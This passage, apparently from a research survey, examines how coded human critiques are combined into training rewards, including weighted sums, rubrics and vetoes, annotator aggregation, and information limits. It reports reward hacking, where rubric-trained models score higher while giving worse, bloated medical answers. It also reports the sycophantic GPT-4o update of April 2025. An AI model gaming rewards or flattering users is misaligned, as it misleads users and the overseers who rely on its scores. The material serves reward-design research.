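Even if two coders agree on every code, the result is a list, and the update rule requires a single number. Someone has to decide how much each code counts, whether praise can make up for a fault, and how to handle several people's comments on the same answer. Developers can infer the weights from what people write, but more often they choose the weights themselves.

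### Inferring the weights from chat messages

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) turned unrestricted chat messages into reward. Pairs of people played a game in which one player, the learner, steered a robot that collected colored shapes. The other, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth, from −10 to 10, and sent the learner messages after each round. The 104 pairs played ten rounds each and produced 1,040 messages, including some irrelevant or exasperated ones that the researchers kept.

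A program splits each message at the punctuation and sorts the pieces into three types. An evaluative piece ("Keep it up excellent") is praise or criticism of what the robot just did. An imperative piece ("Top left would have been better") is about what the robot should have done, and a descriptive piece ("The light-blue squares are high valued") is about the objects. A standard sentiment program then scores the tone from −30 to 30.

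The type determines which features the sentiment applies to, where a feature is a combination of color and shape. For an evaluative message, these are the features of the objects the robot has just collected. For an imperative message they are those of the objects in the corner the teacher named, and for a descriptive message the ones the teacher mentioned. The model then assumes that

sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise

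Each *f* is the share of the message that concerns a feature, and each *w* is the reward for that feature, which the model has to infer. It does this by Bayesian linear regression. Before the first message, every *w* has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 25, so it has about a 95% chance of lying between −10 and 10. The noise has a variance of 0.5. When a message concerns only one feature, the update is

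new mean = old mean + V / (V + 0.5) × (sentiment − old mean)

where V is the current variance. The message about light-blue squares has a sentiment of +13, so the estimate for that feature rises from 0 to 25/25.5 × 13 = 12.7. Its standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.7, which means that a single message nearly settles the question.

Praise is harder to interpret. Suppose the robot has collected three pink squares and two yellow circles when the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", with a sentiment of +17. The squares' share of the collection is 0.6 and the circles' is 0.4, so the robot's estimates rise to 18.9 for pink squares and 12.6 for yellow circles, even if the circles are worthless. If the teacher then writes that yellow circles are bad, with a sentiment of −16, the estimate for circles falls to −15.2 and the estimate for squares rises to 36.4, because the earlier praise must have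 been for the squares. These estimates are well outside the real range of values, but the robot only has to choose the best objects available.

Sumers and colleagues compared three artificial learners. The literal learner follows the steps above. The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions about what people leave unsaid. The third is a small neural network trained on the human games to predict the weights directly from a message and the objects collected. In the table, the live score is the percentage of the highest possible score that a learner earned, averaged over ten rounds with a human teacher. The last column comes from a separate test on recorded messages.

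| Learner | Live score | Descriptive messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | not tested |

The pragmatic learner came close to the human learners, although the humans could also see their score. It assumes that a message without detectable sentiment, such as "pink circles", is praise, and that features the teacher doesn't mention are bad. The second assumption would be a mistake for critiques, because an annotator who doesn't mention the dose probably saw nothing wrong with it or didn't check.

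Critiques would cause other problems too. The neural network mishandled descriptive messages with negative sentiment, which were rare in the game, but "the dose is wrong" is one of these. A sentiment program also measures tone, so a polite warning about a dangerous mistake would have little effect on the reward. And the game had only nine features, which the researchers knew in advance, whereas someone has to write a codebook to list the features of a model's answer.

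### Weighted sums

When developers choose the weights themselves, the usual formula multiplies each code by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.5, clarity 0.3 and brevity 0.2, and each code is +1 or −1. The answer in the dosage critique is wrong, clear and short:

−0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0

An answer that is correct, unclear and long gets the same reward:

0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0

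Training on these rewards does not push the policy toward the correct answer. The request for a source has no effect because the formula has no weight for it.

Changing the weights to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 solves the problem, since the wrong answer gets −0.2 and the correct one +0.2. But if the developer later adds codes for friendly tone and tidy formatting, at 0.15 each, a wrong answer with all four strengths gets +0.1 and a correct answer with none of them gets −0.1. A correct answer is sure to outscore a wrong one only if correctness has more weight than all the other codes combined. Two codes can't both meet this condition, so a developer can't protect both correctness and safety this way.

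A weighted sum also treats the steps on a scale as equal, so moving from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale adds as much as moving from 4 to 5. The weights are usually the same for every question, although brevity matters more to someone in an emergency than to someone writing an essay. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes weighted sums for treating criteria as an unordered checklist when some depend on others. For example, a clear explanation of how to take a medicine earns credit even if the dose is wrong and the clarity makes the mistake easier to follow. The paper proposes adjusting each score for the criteria it depends on before adding the scores together.

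A code may end up with a different weight from the one the developer set. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the average score of responses that satisfy it and the average score of those that don't. Suppose coders never mark a correct answer as wrong, but mark 40% of wrong answers as correct. Correct answers then average +1 and wrong ones −0.2, a gap of 1.2 instead of 2, so a weight of 0.5 has the effect of 0.3. Correctness would then count no more than clarity, if the coders make no mistakes about clarity.

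Equalizing the gaps made rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it with scores from a language model, using the true labels to do the rescaling. The share of groups of responses that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that stretching a small gap also magnifies the random error around it. They got better rankings by capping how much any one criterion could contribute. So it can be useful for an unreliable code to count for less, unless it is the code for dangerous mistakes, in which case the coding itself has to improve.

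### A separate reward model for each fault

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trained a policy on coded faults instead of an overall preference. Annotators read answers by T5-large, a small model even then, and marked three kinds of fault: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages; false or unverifiable passages; and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind.

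The relevance model scores each part of a sentence and the factuality model scores each whole sentence, both giving +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The completeness model scores the whole answer. The policy receives each score at the end of the text it covers, multiplied by that model's weight. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. If the third sentence gives a wrong dose, for example, the reward is lowered at the end of that sentence.

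Wu and colleagues removed the reward models one at a time to see what each contributed. In the table, relevance and factuality are the shares of segments predicted to have no errors of that kind, and completeness is an average score.

| Reward models | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
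| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied large amounts of text from the reference passages. Without the factuality model, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. Without the completeness model, its answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information. A fault the reward doesn't cover can therefore get much worse, even if the policy was fairly good at avoiding it before.

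The scores in the table come from the reward models themselves, which were right only about 70% to 78% of the time. Human judges saw a smaller benefit. They preferred the new policy's answers in 30.5% of cases and those of a policy trained on ordinary preference labels in 24.5%, and called the rest a tie.

Changing the weights had large effects. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight for relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the average answer length rose from 75 to 110 and the share of sentences predicted to be factual rose from 76% to 86%, while the relevance score fell from 0.637 to 0.425. The annotators' markings were the same in both cases, so the difference between brief and thorough answers came entirely from the developers' choice of weight.

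The method still lets good sentences make up for bad ones. An answer with four accurate sentences and one that gives a wrong dose gets 4 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5 for factuality, and the policy can cancel the penalty by adding one more accurate sentence.

### Rubrics

Since 2025, many developers have used rubrics, which are checklists that a language model applies to answers during training. A rubric usually lists criteria for a particular question, such as "states the maximum daily dose", rather than a few general kinds of fault. It works like a codebook applied directly to answers instead of to human critiques of them. Experiments with rubrics are therefore evidence about the arithmetic that combines codes into a reward, but not about how well anyone codes comments.

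In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, based on reference answers. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and those about avoiding pitfalls 0.9. An answer's reward was the total weight of the criteria it met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

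Gunjal and colleagues also let the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than fixed sums. In a test on medical conversations, a policy trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on 1-to-10 scores without a rubric. They consider fixed sums easier to interpret but potentially brittle. With an overall score, the judge weighs the criteria internally, so nobody can look up how much clarity counted against correctness. The reward also covers the whole answer again, so it no longer shows where in the answer a problem occurred, which Wu and colleagues had kept.

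In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) later found that a model can get better at satisfying a rubric while its answers get worse. They trained a model on medical rubrics and had three leading models compare its answers with those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

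Mahmoud and colleagues blame the content of the rubrics. About 90% of the rubric weight is for including something in the answer, because listing facts that should appear is easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. Critiques may help because an annotator can point out a fault that nobody thought to list.

The same study shows that coding errors can become more common during training. It examined criteria that the policy had newly begun to satisfy according to the training judge. With a weak training judge, the share of these that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run. With a better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A frequent mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. A coder's error rate stays the same on a fixed dataset, but it can rise during training because the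 policy learns to write the kind of answer that the coder gets wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the decline it reports to the weighted sum. When researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness, scored on physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case.

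The cause was visible before any training. Editing the original model's answers to name one more checklist item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore drop the key advice, mention one extra item, and still earn a much higher reward.

The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion and changed other parts of the method.

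| Change | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups that count only if all are met | 34.9 |
| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 |

Adjusting the weights recovered none of the loss, while changing the formula recovered a third or more. Most of the loss remained, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may well account for part of it. The harm also depends on the task. On writing tasks, the answers of the model trained with a weighted sum became 16 points more appropriate, and the researchers don't know why. A language model, not a physician, scored all the answers.

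### Limits that no strength can offset

If some faults are unacceptable however good the rest of the answer is, the formula can multiply instead of adding. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward of this kind that OpenAI used to train GPT-5 on safety-related prompts:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores each run from 0 to 1 and are multiplied. A very helpful answer (0.9) with a severe safety violation (0) therefore gets 0. Averaging the scores would give it 0.45. Helpfulness can still compensate for a minor violation. An answer with 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety gets 0.6, while a perfectly safe answer with 0.5 for helpfulness gets 0.5. In a controlled comparison, models trained with the new approach gave safer answers to ambiguous requests than models trained to refuse. But Yuan and colleagues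 also changed other parts of the training, so the comparison doesn't show how much multiplying the scores contributed.

Other methods combine a weighted sum with a veto. *CARE* (2026) reduces the whole reward to zero if an answer breaks any of its constraints against gaming the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. With a similar rule and a codebook that records severity, an answer that drew the dosage critique would get no reward for being clear and short.

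Coding mistakes do more damage when a code is used as a veto. If an answer has to pass four vetoes, and coders independently and wrongly apply each one to 5% of good answers, about 19% of good answers get a reward of zero. Coders often agree least on codes for rare, serious faults, so a developer who wants to use one as a veto should probably have a second person check each case.

Strict rules can also leave a policy with little to learn from. Many current methods generate several answers to the same prompt and reward each one relative to the others, so if all of them score zero, none is rewarded more than the rest. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, about two thirds of the sets of answers had identical rewards when all the criteria formed one group. Giving partial credit within each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, with an appropriateness of 36.3 compared with 36.8.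 For most codes, then, it may be enough to stop counting each one separately, and to save vetoes for the few disqualifying faults.

### Combining several people's judgments

Suppose three annotators comment on the answer about the medicine. One, a pharmacist, reports a dangerous dose, and the other two write only that the answer is clear. If the answer scores 0.9 for quality apart from the danger, and a report of danger sets the reward to zero, the final reward depends on when the formula combines the three critiques.

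| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Take a majority vote on the danger, then apply the veto | 0.9 |
| Apply the veto to each critique, then take the mean | 0.6 |
| Apply the veto if anyone reports danger | 0 |

The majority vote counts two people's silence as evidence that the dose is right, but they may not have checked it, since people mention only what they noticed in a free-text comment. A project can avoid this by recording "not mentioned" separately from "no error", or by asking the other annotators about the dose before counting their votes. The mean keeps some of the warning, but how much depends on how many people without the pharmacist's knowledge happened to comment.

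Preference labels raise a related problem, because a reward model normally has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context. They ask whether a hypothetical college admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students, when most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else.

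Suppose 80% of users are well off and the other 20% are low-income students. Mentioning the grant takes 1 point of benefit from each well-off user and gives each student 10 points. On average, users gain 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should mention it. But in comparisons, each vote counts the same, whether the voter was mildly bored or stood to lose a college education, so the answer without the grant gets 80% of the votes. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these votes scores that answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

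Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. With more than two answers, the resulting ranking may not match what the majority prefers. Suppose three patients and two doctors compare a plain answer, an answer with sources and a technical answer.

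| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three patients | Plain | Sourced | Technical |
| Two doctors | Sourced | Technical | Plain |

The plain answer wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the others. The sourced answer wins only 40% against the plain one but 100% against the technical one, for an average of 70%. It therefore gets the highest reward, although most people prefer the plain answer to it. Without the technical answer, the plain one would have come first. An answer's reward thus depends partly on which other answers are in the dataset.

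The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three patients claim to like the sourced answer least, its average falls to 40% and the plain answer wins. Annotators on an ordinary labeling job are unlikely to plan this, but users who know their feedback trains a product might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how much each person gains or loses. Critiques sometimes include this information, as when a student writes, "I couldn't afford college without this."

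Researchers tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward model's training data didn't show which criterion they had used. When the model scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, it rated the harmful response higher for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. However, the second model was only about as accurate as a coin toss at judging helpfulness.

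Their alternative is to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A response with both favorable and unfavorable labels gets a wide range. Using the low end of the range as the reward cut the share of harmful choices to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The policy still gets one number, but that number reflects disagreement that an average would hide.

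### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a new signal to a reward reduces the influence of the signals already there. Suppose a developer's main reward model gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, so the frank answer wins. Users rate the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the developer adds these ratings to the reward with a weight of 0.5, the totals are 1.0 for the frank answer and 1.05 for the flattering one. The flattering answer now wins, even though the main reward model hasn't changed.

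OpenAI believes something similar happened to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In late April 2025 the company released an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, which probably made the shift worse.

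Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks didn't test for it. The company weighed these remarks against the favorable numbers and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release, and later said that launching it had been the wrong decision.

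OpenAI doesn't describe sorting the testers' comments into categories, so this was not a coding study. It also published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Still, OpenAI collected a written or spoken warning and gave it less weight than the measurements. It has since committed to blocking a launch because of such warnings, even when the measurements look good.

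## How to measure what survives coding

Information theory can put an upper limit on how much of the information in a critique survives in a code or a reward. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fact about a comma and a fact about a lethal dose can contain the same number of bits, so a project also has to test whether the information that survives is the part that matters.

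### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a record measures how unpredictable it is:

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each value the record can take. A thumbs vote that is up half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If 90% of the votes are up, entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because anyone could usually guess the vote without seeing it. A record can't carry more information than its entropy, which gives these limits for a single item:

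| Record | Upper limit | What it takes to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 1 bit | Both votes are equally common |
| Preference on a six-level scale | 2.58 bits | All six levels are equally common |
| Twelve checkboxes | 12 bits | Annotators tick each box half the time, independently of the others |
| One code present in 3% of critiques | 0.19 bits | The coder makes no mistakes |

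HelpSteer3-Preference had twelve boxes for faults. If annotators ticked each one for 10% of responses, the boxes could record at most 5.6 bits per response instead of 12, and less if some faults tended to occur together.

High entropy doesn't guarantee any useful information. An annotator who votes by flipping a coin produces a full bit of entropy and tells us nothing about the response. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another:

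I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose half of all critiques allege a factual error, and a coder randomly records the wrong answer 10% of the time. Anyone who sees the code can be 90% sure whether the critique alleged an error, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The code therefore carries 0.53 bits of the original 1 bit, so a 10% error rate loses nearly half the information.

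Rare codes can lose even more information. If 3% of critiques report a danger, and the coder misses half of them but never raises a false alarm, the code carries 0.08 of the possible 0.19 bits.

### Later steps can't restore what coding drops

Suppose the code depends only on the critique and the reward depends only on the code. Then

I(critique; reward) ≤ I(critique; code)

This rule is the data-processing inequality. If the codes leave out the sentence number, no choice of weights can bring it back.

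A later step can also avoid losing more information. In the earlier example with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a wrong, clear, short answer and a correct, unclear, long one both got a reward of 0, so the sum lost information. With weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, all eight combinations of the three codes get different totals, so anyone who knows the weights can recover the codes from the reward.

The inequality limits only the information that the reward can get from the critique. A reward model also receives the answer, so it may detect a wrong dose without the critique, and it learns from thousands of other labels. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) applies the inequality to everything a designer tells a system. If the whole message has k bits, the reward can't contain more than k bits about what the designer really wants. For 40,000 preferences on a six-level scale, k is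 at most about 103,000, a much looser limit than the 2.58 bits for a single preference.

### The argument in STRIDE

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, use entropy to argue for feedback in words. Their method trains one model to solve problems while a second model checks each step in writing. If R is the reward and Z is the guidance a perfect teacher would give, then

I(R; Z) ≤ H(R)

A reward of 0 or 1 provides at most 1 bit of guidance. A solution can go wrong in far more than two ways, so very different mistakes must share a reward. Their example is the equation 2x + 5 = 13. One faulty solution continues with 2x = 13 + 5, and another jumps straight to x = 3. Both get 0.2, but according to the written feedback, the first handled the 5 wrongly and the second skipped steps. Written feedback can also leave out the main point, since the second comment doesn't mention that x should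 be 4.

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on preferences as the "maximal compression of verbal feedback".

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't show that scalar rewards lose anything important. A scalar can have more than two values, and a score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places can carry up to 6.7 bits. A developer could in principle give every possible critique its own number and use that as the reward without losing any information. That reward would be useless for training, because the policy update uses only the number's sign and size. The bottleneck is how training uses the number, which entropy doesn't measure.

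Text also contains a lot of information that training doesn't need. Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so the dosage critique contains something like 160 bits. Many of those bits only specify the wording. If annotators had eight equally likely ways of saying that the dose was wrong, recording which one they chose would take 3 bits and add no information about the answer.

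A few well-chosen bits can be more useful than many others. According to the survey, scoring each step of a solution works substantially better than scoring the whole solution once. Neither format keeps any words from the feedback, but the step scores show roughly where the mistake is.

Zhang and colleagues call their argument a rate-distortion analysis. Rate-distortion theory asks how few bits are enough to keep the average damage below a chosen level, so it requires a measure of damage, called the distortion. *STRIDE* doesn't define one, and the answer depends on it. For a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability p, where p is at most one half, the fewest bits that keep the error rate down to D are

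H(p) − H(D) if D is less than p, and otherwise 0

Recording a yes-or-no fact that is true half the time takes at least 0.53 bits per critique if a 10% error rate is acceptable. For a danger that appears in 3% of critiques, a 3% error rate takes no bits, because a coder can achieve it by marking every critique harmless. If a missed danger counts as 100 errors, marking every critique harmless causes an average of 3 errors per critique, so it becomes worth using bits to record the danger.

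*STRIDE*'s written feedback led to better results on mathematics tests than scores for each step did. This is stronger evidence for written feedback than the entropy argument.

### What many labels reveal together

Many labels together can reveal a pattern that no single label shows. Suppose people give a thumbs-down to 70% of answers with a wrong dose and to 40% of other answers. One vote doesn't reveal why it was cast, but with 100 answers of each kind, the gap between the two rates is more than four times its standard error. A reward model that can recognize a wrong dose could learn from these votes to penalize it.

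Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for such patterns in seven preference datasets. For each pair of responses, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then used a small neural network to represent each difference with 32 features, about four of which were active for any one pair. They used a language model to describe the features in words, such as "uses emojis".

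Next, they used the features to predict which response people chose. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. Averaged across datasets, the features kept 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement.

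A few simple features therefore account for most of what can be predicted about these choices. But the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, and they doubt that embeddings capture correctness at all, so this result provides little evidence about wrong doses.

One dataset also contained annotators' written explanations, which the network never saw. When a language model compared 5,000 of them with the network's features, 60.4% matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. This shows that annotators often mention differences the network can detect. But the network found its features by comparing responses, without using the labels, so the match doesn't show that annotators' labels would identify which difference mattered to them.

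### When more labels don't help

Rare faults are hard to learn from comparisons because few pairs contain one answer with the fault and one without it. If 1% of answers contain a dangerous dose, about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, or 800 pairs out of 40,000. If 1 in 10,000 answers contains one, there will be about 8 such pairs. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) derives a similar result for agents that learn different kinds of behavior. The chance that a comparison is informative about one particular kind falls roughly in proportion to the number of kinds. Developers can deliberately pair dangerous answers with safe ones, but they first have to know about the danger, and a single critique may be enough to alert them.

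A fault that people rarely notice causes a different problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(η + βΔ)))

Here Δ is how much better A actually is, β is how well annotators can see the difference, and η is any habit that favors A, such as preferring a familiar format. Suppose η is 0 and Δ is 2. If annotators see the difference clearly (β = 1), 88% choose A. If it is hard to see (β = 0.1), only 55% do. But 55% also choose A when they see clearly and the answers are almost equally good (Δ = 0.2), so the labels can't distinguish a small difference from one that is hard to see.

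The number of labels needed to learn which answer is better is proportional to 1/(β²Δ²). If attention (β) falls to a tenth, a project needs 100 times as many labels, and if β is 0, no number of labels is enough.

Uneven attention can also produce the wrong ranking even when the majority is right in every comparison. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A's advantage is hard to see. People choose A over B 52% of the time, A over C 52% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. If each comparison is equally common, B wins 60.5% of its comparisons and A wins 52%, so a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks B first. Collecting more labels at the same choice rates would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the model's scores without correcting the ranking.

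No set of scores fits these results exactly, because the first and third figures would require A to beat C about 75% of the time. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, Xing found more inconsistency of this kind than chance would explain.

A critique can help explain a close vote by distinguishing "I couldn't check the dose" from "both are equally good." But an annotator who overlooks a wrong dose won't write about it either. Response times may also help. In a separate dataset of perceptual comparisons, they added information about the size of a difference beyond what the choices provided.

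Labels also can't separate two attributes that always occur together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one blue. A reward model can fit all the labels by preferring red, then choose the small box when the colors are reversed. The comment "it picks up the large box" removes the ambiguity. In the paper's simulations, using such reasons made reward models up to 1.5 times as accurate when attributes that had occurred together no longer did.

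People can give a reason without writing free text. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) propose asking people which features they prefer as well as which example. A checkbox for "size" would solve the robot's problem, but only if someone had included it.

Collecting more labels can't recover context that wasn't recorded, such as which votes came from doctors. If doctors cast 20% of the votes and only they want sources, sourced answers get 20% of the votes, the same share they would get if every voter wanted sources 20% of the time.

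Recording who cast each vote helps show how preferences differ between people. In one such dataset, Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although the dataset as a whole strongly favored lists. Recording identities is less helpful for showing how preferences change with the question. In the same dataset, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning, so they probably weren't hostile to the topic. The examples suggested that they disliked the emphasis on sustainability because it had nothing to do with their questions. A reward model could learn from these votes to penalize sustainability even when someone asks about it. A comment like "I didn't ask about this" would have shown that the objection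 was to irrelevance.

### Predicting an annotator's later choices

Shannon's measures assume a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but is worthless to someone who can't decrypt it. They therefore define usable information by how much a record improves the predictions of a particular class of models:

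usable information = loss without the record − loss with the record

The loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the best model in the class assigns to the observed outcome.

Suppose a predictor without any record of an annotator's earlier critiques gives each of the annotator's actual choices a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit per choice. The probability rises to 0.7 with codes from those critiques and to 0.8 with their full text. The losses are then 0.51 and 0.32 bits, so the codes provide 0.49 bits of usable information and the text provides 0.68. The codes keep about 72% of the information this predictor could use from the text.

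Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues calculated such a ratio in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025). A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the person's values. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings from the description, the original ratings, demographic details or no information about the person. The researchers trained the predictors on half the people and tested them on the other half.

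In all four large datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the usable information in the original ratings. Demographic details added little, except in a survey of political opinions. The result depended on which model wrote the descriptions. Those written by the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, helped in all four datasets, but those written by two smaller models gave no significant improvement in one of them. The experiment compressed ratings into text, but the same method could measure how much information survives when coders compress critiques into codes.

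Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase during processing. Codes may therefore work better than text for a small predictor with little training data, even though they can't contain anything the text lacks. Repeating the test with a stronger predictor shows whether it can extract more information from the text.

A reason can score well just by restating the choice it explains, as with the scripted openings in HelpSteer3. *RORA* (2024) describes the same problem. *REV* (2022) corrects for it by comparing each reason with a statement that only combines the question and the answer, and counting only what the reason adds. Using a critique to predict the annotator's choices about other responses avoids most of the problem.

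A test for what coding loses will sometimes find nothing, because some reasons carry no extra information about a preference. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) shows this mathematically and argues that reasons help most when a model trained without them would be overconfident.

An average can hide the loss of a rare code, as it can with accuracy and agreement, so a project should measure the loss separately for choices that involve serious faults.

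### Rebuilding the critique and repairing the response

A reconstruction test directly measures how much of a critique survives coding. One person lists the points in the original critique. A second person, who sees only the answer and the codes, writes down what the annotator probably said. A third compares the two lists and counts how many points the second person recovered and how many they invented.

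The test needs a control, because the second person can guess some points from the answer alone. A pharmacist would spot the wrong dose and know that it should be 5 mg without seeing any codes. Suppose people recover three of the dosage critique's seven points from the answer alone and five when they also see the codes. The codes have then preserved two of the four points that people couldn't get from the answer, or half.

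*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a whole dataset of preference labels into written principles, which a language model can use to label the same pairs again. If the new labels match most of the originals, the principles describe the data well, though they may still differ from the annotators' real reasons.

A repair test checks whether the coded record is good enough to act on. Editors improve the same answer using either the critique or its codes, and judges who don't know which each editor used compare the results. If the critique says the dose in sentence three should be 5 mg, an editor who has it can make the correction directly, while an editor who has only "factual error −1" has to find the mistake and look up the dose. A third group of editors gets neither, which shows how much editors would fix without feedback.

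*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports a repair test of critiques written by two small reward models. One model was trained to match human critiques, and the other only on whether it chose the right response. Gemini 2.5 Pro edited answers under instructions to make only the changes the critiques called for. After the edits, 87.2% of the answers to a set of programming problems were correct with the first model's critiques and 82.3% with the second's. On mathematics, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. The experiment compares two sources of text, so it doesn't show how text compares with codes. The editor was also much stronger than the reward models, so it may have made up for vague critiques.

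### Right choices with flawed critiques

A reward model can predict which response people prefer without capturing their reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often this happens in generative reward models, which write a critique before choosing a response. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the response that people preferred, its critique was flawed 26.10% of the time. The figure was 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging.

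In one example, a model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It chose the same answer as the human annotator, but it cited that answer's structure and called both factually correct, while the annotator had objected to historical errors in the other answer. A model that guesses between two options is right half the time. The same study found far fewer mismatches between the model's reasons and the annotator's in mathematics, where it is hard to reach the correct answer by faulty reasoning.

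A critique counted as "flawed" if Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that it differed too much from the one a person had written for HelpSteer3. A critique that pointed out a real problem the annotator had missed could therefore be counted as flawed.

To check the method, the researchers labeled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and compared these labels with the verdicts of language models.

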